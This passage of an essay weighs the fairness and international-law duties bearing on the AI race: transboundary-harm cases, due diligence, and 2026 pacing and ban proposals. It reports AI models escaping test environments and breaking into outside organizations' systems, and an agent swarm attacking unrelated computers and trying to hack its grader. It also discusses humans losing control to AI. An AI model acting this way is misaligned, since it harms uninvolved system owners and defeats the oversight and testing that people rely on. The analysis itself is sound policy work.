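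Häggström asks for a weaker form of consent than the taxi example suggests. If every person had a veto, nobody could undertake a large project, and much of the progress that made people richer would never have happened. He proposes collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. In 2025 he saw no such elections. A supporter of the race could answer that voters rarely get such elections about any technology, and that they chose the governments that now promote AI. That answer has some force within one country, but American voters cannot consent for Indonesians, who would share the danger.

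### Who carries the risk and who collects the gains

Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models being tested in 2026 reached the internet from their test environments and gained unauthorized access to the systems of organizations uninvolved in the tests. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. These disclosures explain why the Accord mentions models that hack other systems in unintended ways.

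The incidents are weak evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe. Companies test models partly to find dangerous behavior early, and these companies did report what they found. A secretive government might not have reported it, which supports the claim that an open society would build AI more safely. But Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The incidents are better evidence about who bears the risk. The people who ran those systems had not agreed to the test and had no chance to prepare for it because, like the people of Rongelap, they didn't know it would reach them until it did.

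The gains from the race are distributed differently from its risks. According to Basu, Anthropic used its leaked share prospectus to set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors can weigh the warning against the expected profit and decide not to buy, but people who own no shares face the same risks without that choice.

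Companies can reply that profits are only a small part of the benefit. A new drug helps patients who own no shares in its maker, and cheap AI services could bring good medical or legal advice to people who could never afford it. Investors may also lose their money. This is a good answer to the claim that only shareholders gain, but it does not make the exchange fair in Hansson's sense, because the catastrophe would reach everyone, while the benefits reach a poor country only if the companies and governments that control the technology allow it. They could improve the bargain by guaranteeing access to medicines or a share of the revenue, but the Accord's four layers cover only safety controls.

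### Whether stopping is still possible

The reasons for not dismantling a nuclear arsenal overnight hardly apply to superintelligence. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody has to dismantle or guard it, and no ally has planned its defense around it. A government that declined to build it would fear what a rival might do, but would not give up any protection it now has.

Part of the danger, however, is inherited. AI models already exist, thousands of engineers know how to build more, and companies have spent heavily on chips. Some developers release their models openly, which the Action Plan encourages, and nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it. A state that fixes security flaws in these systems, or defends its hospitals and power grids against them, is managing an existing danger. Training a more capable model is different because it deliberately adds abilities. Each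 such model counts as a new danger and needs its own justification, by the same test that distinguishes maintaining a nuclear arsenal from expanding it.

Stopping the race will probably become harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a ban on large data centers much less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies could gradually hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, until people lose the skills to take them back and switching the systems off would cut off everyone's livelihood. A future president might then say truthfully that the danger had existed for too long to be removed.

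The prospect that control will become impossible is a better reason to decide soon than to speed up the race, while restraint still requires little sacrifice and a few governments can enforce it. Some supporters of the race want to hurry so that the right country is ahead when control becomes impossible.

### The five questions

The United States could proceed more safely by seeking an agreement before it races, or by regulating its own companies so that none gains by neglecting safety. It could also share safety research with its rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI system, so rivals can share methods of control without trusting each other. Some of this research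 could also help a rival build better systems, so officials would have to choose what to share.

Racing to build transformative AI may lower the risk if a reckless rival is nearly certain to build it soon and the leader can win without becoming reckless itself. The public evidence does not strongly support either condition. Racing is plainly more dangerous than mutual restraint, and governments know too little about whether restraint is achievable to dismiss it.

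Everyone would bear the risk of a global catastrophe. Smaller harms, such as a break-in by an AI model during testing, fall on whoever is connected to the same network. The largest gains would go to the companies that own the systems and to the countries that tax and protect them, though patients and consumers elsewhere could also gain a great deal.

A president and six executives agreed to the Accord, but non-participants have agreed to nothing comparable, and the United States has resisted giving them a say through international institutions. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in February, called for rejecting global governance in favor of what the administration calls real AI sovereignty. A country may well want control over its own AI systems, but having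 it would not protect the country from a system that somebody else has lost control of.

The American government could stop its own companies, and their boards could act on an auditor's warning, though the Accord sets no penalty for ignoring one. Outside the United States, the main check is the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but only states with strong intelligence services could carry it out, and it could start a war. Companies could compensate another organization for a break-in, but neither they nor their governments could compensate the world if a system escaped control on a large scale.

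## The legal duty to prevent harm across borders

A government that lets a company do something dangerous on its territory may be legally responsible to the countries that would suffer if it went wrong. International lawyers developed this rule over more than a century, from disputes about warships, smoke and fallout. It requires due diligence, which means taking care to prevent serious harm beyond the state's borders. The more control a state has over a danger, the more care it is expected to take. A state that has taken enough care does not break the rule, even if harm occurs.

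The United States argued for a demanding version of this standard after its Civil War. A British shipyard had built the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship that captured or burned more than sixty Union merchant ships. The United States said that Britain, as a neutral, should have kept the ship in port. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, quotes the American argument that diligence should be proportioned to "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". On that argument, Britain owed more care than a weaker state because it was the leading naval power of the day. Britain replied that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition, and in 1872 they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million.

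### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulfur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to let three arbitrators settle the dispute. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that the arbitrators awarded $78,000 in 1938 for the damage since 1932. In their final award of 1941, they held Canada responsible under international law for the conduct of the private company that ran the smelter.

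They also stated a general rule that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice traces the modern duty to this rule. It applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the complaining state had clear and convincing evidence of injury. On its own, the rule does little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

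The arbitrators found no damage since October 1937, but they still ordered permanent controls because damage might return. Scientists had tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft and learned that it could collect above the valley overnight and sink when the morning sun warmed the ground. The smelter could stay open if it limited its emissions according to the season and the weather. No international tribunal had ruled on air pollution before, so the arbitrators drew on lawsuits between American states. They also cited a Swiss court that had stopped one canton's target shooting because it endangered a neighboring canton. The court later let the shooting resume with better protection, although some risk remained.

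### French fallout in the Pacific

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in 1966. In 1955, American lawyers had debated whether such tests were legal, but no court had ruled on the question. Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973. Australia argued that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty whether or not anyone fell ill, because France had taken away its right to decide what radiation its people would be exposed to. France refused to appear, but it had already told Australia that the fallout was negligible and that tests broke no rule unless someone could show they had caused damage.

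In June 1973 the Court, by eight votes to six, told France to avoid tests that would drop fallout on the two countries while the cases continued. It said the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage. This was a much lower standard of proof than the one in the Trail case, although the order was meant only to protect both sides until a judgment. France tested again that year and the next.

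In 1974, French officials said publicly that they would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France and that nothing remained to decide. Australia and New Zealand had won an end to atmospheric testing, but the Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, which left open whether a state may expose another country's people to a small risk without their consent.

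### What the 2001 articles require

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out what a state should do before anyone is hurt. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that could cause significant harm in other countries, or to their ships on the high seas. This includes activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. The test for risk is what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government cannot escape the duty by underestimating a danger or failing to look for it.

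A state has this duty wherever it has control, even if that control is unlawful. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa, which had continued to rule Namibia without any legal right, was still answerable for what it did there. The Commission quotes the Court's reason, that liability rests on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title".

A dangerous activity needs the state's authorization, and before it begins the state must make sure that somebody assesses the harm it could do to people, property and the environment abroad. The company may write the assessment, but the Commission expects the state to name an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

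If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and give them the information the assessment is based on. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. Any of them can ask for consultations, and the state must take part in good faith. They have no veto, so if the talks fail, the state may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. A country that has not been notified but has good reason to suspect a danger can ask for an explanation. If the explanation does not satisfy it, the two governments must consult, and the activity may have to stop for a reasonable period while they do. The state must also inform the people at risk, including those in other countries, and find out their views.

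Governments may withhold information vital to their national security, but they must still give as much as they can, such as a general description of the risk and the harm it could cause. Under this rule, the United States could have kept the design of the Bravo bomb secret in 1954, but it would have had to tell Japan how the ash could harm a fishing crew.

The consultations are supposed to reach an "equitable balance of interests". The factors include the size of the risk, the importance of the activity to the state that wants it, and whether that state could do it elsewhere or by safer means. The Commission gives none of them priority. According to an International Law Commission report, some governments asked during the drafting of the articles whether this bargaining would dilute the duty of care, and the expert in charge of the draft answered that it would not. The worry was reasonable,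 because a government that highly values its own project can usually find that the balance favors it.

The articles also set different rules for starting a dangerous activity and continuing one. A state that adopts them must review the dangerous activities already under way, but it may give operators time to comply and let them continue during the review. A major change to an existing activity, such as the large-scale use of new technology, needs authorization before it begins, much as a new activity does.

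The articles themselves do not bind states. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the General Assembly "took note" of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Their core is still binding, because the International Court of Justice has held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

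### The climate opinion of 2025

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on states' legal obligations concerning climate change. The opinion was unanimous, as only four earlier advisory opinions had been, according to the American Society of International Law. Some governments had argued that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage from one country to another, as in the Trail Smelter case, and not a global process to which every country contributes. The Court rejected this argument. The duty applies even if nobody can tell which state's emissions caused a particular flood.

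The Court described due diligence as a duty of conduct. A state does not have to succeed in preventing harm, but it must use all the means reasonably available to it. What is reasonable depends partly on the state's capacity, so a rich country with the technology to cut its emissions must do more than a poor one. The Court also expects more care when harm is more likely or would be more serious.

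A great power usually ranks high on both counts, since it has the most money and expertise and often runs the most dangerous activities. The Court accepted that states have different responsibilities for the climate, and it concluded that stronger states therefore bear heavier burdens. Its reasoning gives strong states no extra freedom to endanger others.

The Court called the standard of care required for climate change "stringent", partly because the danger is "indisputably established" and governments have an agreed scientific body to consult. There is no such agreement about AI. The general rule that greater danger requires greater care can apply to AI, but a lawyer could not simply apply the climate finding to it.

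### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life.

The precautionary principle holds that if an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures to prevent it. Governments adopted a well-known environmental version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has since become a general principle of international law, and that treaties and courts have extended it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology.

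They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers whose likelihood is unclear, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI among the disputed ones and argue that precaution still applies, because proof might come too late. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also rely on a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks".

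Their argument can be brought before several international courts and committees as a complaint about the right to life. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but a state must protect people from dangers that private companies create. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

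Some of these legal authorities offer weaker support than they seem to. Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's 2022 decision on islanders in the Torres Strait, north of Australia, who feared that the rising sea would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered that danger and upheld their complaint on other rights, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. In one of the European cases, methane exploded at a garbage dump near Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people. Experts had warned officials about methane at that dump two years earlier, which is much more specific than the warnings about AI.

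The status of precaution is also disputed, as the article acknowledges in its footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general or customary law. Some lawyers think precaution only permits states to regulate. On that reading, a government could restrict risky AI products without breaking its trade agreements, but it would not have to.

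Precaution can also support opposite policies. An official who fears a reckless foreign AI program can invoke it to justify building faster, and someone waiting for a cure can invoke it against delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this criticism of strong versions of the precautionary principle, though he accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That exception only partly helps Druzin and colleagues, because supporters of the race also say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Precaution therefore does not settle whether a country should race, but it gives much clearer support to supervising the companies at home, which a government can do whether or not it races.

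### How far the duty reaches

The 2001 articles cover only harm that comes from an activity's physical consequences. In the Commission's example, an accidental explosion in a weapons store would count, but a later decision to use the weapons in war would not, because a policy choice comes between the storage and the harm. A human decision also comes in between if somebody uses a released AI model to design a disease. A model that escapes its test environment and shuts down a foreign power grid is more like the explosion, since nobody chose to attack the grid. But the harm would travel as computer instructions, and no international court has decided whether that counts as a physical consequence.

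Older cases that did not involve pollution, such as the *Alabama* dispute, fill part of this gap. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This rule is not limited to the environment, and it could cover a company whose models keep breaking into foreign computers. But it applies only if the government knew about the acts, which is harder to show than that it should have known.

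Due diligence also allows a state to carry out a dangerous activity if it takes enough care. So existing law may require governments to regulate AI, but it does not forbid them to develop it. Druzin and colleagues mostly ask for regulation, but at one point they say that no government should allow an AI product onto the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. No developer could meet that condition, and the law does not clearly impose it. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that precaution does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues prefer Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent, written when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French testing. He argued that a state creating a danger should have to show that its activity is safe, because that state holds most of the information. The Commission's articles come closer to his view,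 since under them the state of origin is expected to carry more of the burden of showing that it took proper care.

A government could also admit that it had broken the rule and plead necessity, the law's version of the lesser-evil justification. The Commission set out the conditions in its separate 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state that helped to cause the emergency cannot use the plea, and a state whose plea succeeds may still have to pay compensation.

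Hungary pleaded necessity after it stopped work on dams that it had agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the project threatened the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that wanted to start a dangerous project, rather than stop one as Hungary did, would find the conditions for this defense harder to meet. To justify training a powerful AI before a rival did, it would have to show that negotiation could not work, that the rival's success was imminent, that it had not itself encouraged the race, and that the risk it was adding did not threaten everyone else's survival.

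Self-defense is even less suitable. The United Nations Charter allows it in response to an armed attack, and some states extend this to attacks that are about to happen, but a rival's training run is neither. Self-defense excuses what a state does to its attacker, and the Commission left open how far it excuses harm to third countries. Even the possible exception in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons was limited to extreme cases of self-defense.

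The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can enforce the rule against a great power. The arbitrators could control the smelter at Trail because both governments had agreed in advance to obey them. France ignored the Court's order in 1973. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and with reservations. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes that the climate opinion is not binding.

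Human rights bodies offer less help than Druzin and colleagues hope, at least to people in other countries. The United States has ratified the main civil rights treaty but denies that it applies outside American territory. China has signed it without ratifying it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can owe duties to people abroad if its activities harm them, but the United States never joined the treaty that the court applies. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate case that applicants had brought against 32 countries where they did not live.

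A legal rule can have some effect even when no court can enforce it. France stopped testing in the atmosphere while the case against it was pending, although it never admitted that the Court had authority over it. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. A country uninvolved in an activity can therefore object to it without proving a special injury. If courts extended this principle to AI, Brazil or Nigeria could complain about a dangerous training run in California before any damage occurred, though they might still lack a court able to hear the complaint.

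### A training run under the 2001 articles

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with ten times as much computing power as any before it. Its engineers expect the model to be very good at breaking into computer systems, and they put the chance that it will escape their control and cause a global disaster at 1 in 1,000. If we leave aside the doubt about physical consequences, this risk fits the articles' description of a low probability of disastrous harm. The table compares what the articles would require with what would happen now.

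| Step | What the articles would require | Would it happen today? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A study of possible harm abroad before the run, with the government answerable for the conclusions | Partly. Companies assess their own models, and the government does not have to accept responsibility for the results |
| Authorization | Government permission before the run starts | No. Federal law requires no license to train a model |
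| Notification | A warning to the countries at risk, then up to six months for their reply | No |
| Consultation | Talks in good faith with any of those countries that asks | No, unless the government chose to hold them |
| Public information | An explanation to the people at risk, and a chance for them to give their views | Partly. Companies publish safety reports, usually when they release a model, but need not ask what people abroad think |
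| Monitoring | Continued checks and exchange of information during the run | Partly. The company would watch the run, but would not have to share what it learned with other governments |

The assessment step is the closest to being met. Under the White House Accord, the company would have promised internal controls and an outside auditor. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among those risks. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing regulation did not address extinction, but these rules came into force later and weaken that claim. However, the European rules protect people in Europe, and neither law requires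 the company to get a government's permission before training.

Authorization would be the largest change. The federal government has the power to require it without another country's agreement, as it does for nuclear reactors. The authority would have to review a training run at intervals and be able to stop it, because the risk can change after a permit is granted. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and a model can likewise develop abilities during training that nobody predicted.

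A global disaster would affect every country, so the government would have many states to notify. The Commission suggests using international organizations in such cases, so the government could send one notice through the United Nations. Secrecy would not excuse a failure to notify them, since officials could describe the kind of accident they feared without revealing how the model worked. The six-month delay would be a greater burden. Companies in a close race would consider that a very long time, and the government would probably say that a rival was not waiting.

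In consultations, some countries would have stronger complaints than others. The balance of interests depends partly on the standard of care that the complaining state applies to its own comparable activities. If China trained similar models with no better safeguards, it could not easily demand that the American company do more, although the Commission adds that a highly developed state may have to meet a higher standard than its neighbors. The United States could not make the same reply to a country that trains no such models. It would have to explain why its project was important enough to justify the risk to that country's people, and say whether it could get the same benefits from a smaller or slower run.

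## Proposals that treat responsibility as a reason to slow AI

The company in that example could start its training run tomorrow without telling any foreign government. During 2026, politicians, researchers and some of the people who build the models proposed ways to change this. Most favor pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development, and a few want development to stop. Like the supporters of the race, they think those who can build the most powerful AI have a special responsibility for what it does, but they take this as a reason to hold back.

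### A channel for warnings

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have both accepted only the mildest of these measures. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists this item seventh. Before that, the two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

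The arrangement requires little of either side. In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would share ways of testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither government promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

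The channel would still make it easier to meet the old duty to warn other states of danger. A model loose on foreign networks calls for such a warning, as the mines did in the Corfu Channel case. But the channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so it wouldn't require anyone to tell Kenya if an American model broke into a hospital's computers there.

Two days before Trump and Xi met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, had listed these gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks should cover. It said the two sides should define a major risk, decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and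 set consequences for failing to report. It also said that more countries should be heard, because the whole of society would bear the results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and to major military operations at another, which is a much narrower promise. The Chinese accounts were vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's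 account.

If the agreement holds, it goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, not how quickly or carefully companies build it. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, modeled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. The maritime talks show that rivals can keep such meetings going for years, but China canceled them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel that closed whenever relations were bad would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most likely.

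### Preparing to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. The letter leaves open when anyone should use these tools. The signers are among the people who best know how fast the work is going, but they could not commit their employers to anything. Other countries would have a say only if the United States invited them into the effort.

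Five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on the frontier labs to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the framework among themselves, third parties would be able to verify it, and it would stay in place until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. The lawmakers did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

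They said the labs had a "moral responsibility" to address problems they had themselves "set in motion". That makes the duty depend on what the companies have done, much as Thomson's surgeon owes his patients something because he poisoned them. The duty gives the labs no extra freedom in how they respond. But the proposal leaves the same few companies to negotiate the terms, and the people at risk would have to rely on the outside verifiers. American competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce.

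The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to involve many more countries. In a November 30 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

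The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Brazil and Indonesia would therefore help write the compact, although neither has a leading AI company. Nigeria would have an indirect voice through the African Union, and the Marshall Islands would have none. G20 agreements require consensus and are not legally binding, so the United States could weaken the text or ignore it afterward. In Shenzhen, Trump said that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for international agreement could delay a government's regulation of its own companies for a long time.

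### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for pacing from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

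That incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally disobedient swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now see how things go wrong in current models, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

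The September plan had three steps, which Amodei said need not happen in strict order:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way
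- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let the evaluators in. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

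Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for public debate. The plan gives that say mainly to citizens of the democracies where the companies are based. People in Ghana, for example, would depend on decisions made in Washington and, if the third step succeeded, in Beijing.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also says that companies have to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Whether they can slow down and still stay ahead of authoritarian states depends on the size of their lead.

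If the leader slows down while its nearest authoritarian rival carries on as before, it stays in front only if the delay is shorter than its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. One 90-day wait would leave about three months of that lead, and two would use up nearly all of it. Each wait would actually shorten the lead by somewhat less than 90 days, because engineers could go on working with older models.

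Amodei hopes a slowdown can gain a year or two, which is two to four times the estimated six-month US lead over China. Such a slowdown keeps the United States ahead only if China also slows down or is held back. Amodei wants both, through talks with Beijing and strict export controls on advanced chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If the lead depends mainly on chips, it could be much longer than six months, although Chinese companies have built strong models with fewer chips.

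The two aims are consistent, but each method makes the other harder to carry out. The United States would be asking China to slow down for everyone's safety while denying it chips and openly saying that it intends to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again, this time including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Beijing could reasonably conclude that pacing was a way of keeping it in second place. American officials could answer that without the controls they would have nothing to offer in exchange and no lead that would allow the United States to slow down.

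Like Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead", Amodei's plan may leave the leader no time to spare. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A harder case arises if the company thinks it could build AI safely with another year of work but a Chinese rival is four months behind. If the ban on letting an authoritarian state go first is absolute, the company has to hurry, and it can pace its work only when doing so sacrifices nothing important.

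Amodei's best answer is that the danger depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice. He is right about this, and it is why racing was easier to defend in the earlier race calculation when the leader's own system was less risky. He also believes that a careful company in the lead pushes others toward better practices, partly because rivals notice that recruits choose it for its practices. Yet he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. If the danger is anywhere near that high, a four-month lead over China would be a poor reason to give up a year of safety work.

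### A ban in one country

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

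*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. The narrower version partly meets this objection because it would target a way of developing AI instead of a list of abilities that useful products may share. But AI already writes a good deal of code at AI companies, so Congress would still have to define how much help from a model turns ordinary engineering into self-improvement.

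American voters could influence the bill through their representatives, which is close to the democratic consent that Häggström asked for. People elsewhere would have no vote on it, but they would have less need of one than they would for a training run, since the bill would keep American companies from endangering them. However, it would not reach companies in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the world might gain about six months. Removing much of the remaining danger would also require a treaty.

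### A halt in every country

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Under the treaty, governments would therefore stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing systems.

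The draft would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model at 10^24. Anyone planning to use more than 10^22 would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. These limits are low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the upper limit.

To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and put inspectors in the data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. If each chip performed about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly four years to reach the upper limit and about two weeks to reach the lower one. A small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model but not a leading one, unless its owner found a more efficient method.

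That possibility explains the most controversial part of the draft, a ban on some research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If this continued, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 after a little more than four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

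The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. They could add other states with enough power or influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number small so that the rules can change quickly. All other states could join the agreement and in return receive security and access to AI for permitted uses. States that refused might face sanctions, and a state that tried to build superintelligence might face other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

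This proposal resembles Roosevelt's plan for four policemen, but with only two. It is fairer in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits on AI training as other countries. But they would decide on enforcement, and enforcing the limits by attacking a data center in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that kills people in countries with no AI industry. Great powers would again be putting others at risk for the sake of order, and they would need a better justification than their rank.

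### Limits and conditions

A limit bars developers from going past a certain point, however careful they are, while a condition lets them continue as long as they take certain steps. The table shows which of these each proposal would impose.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Limit or condition | Do non-participants get a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Neither. It adds a promise to warn | No |
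| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | The US government and any partners | Neither yet. It asks for the means to impose a limit | Only through governments that join |
| State lawmakers' framework | Frontier companies | Condition | No, apart from outside verifiers |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Condition | Some do, through G20 members |
| Amodei's plan | Companies, then governments | Mostly a condition, with short limits on speed | Mainly citizens of democracies with frontier companies |
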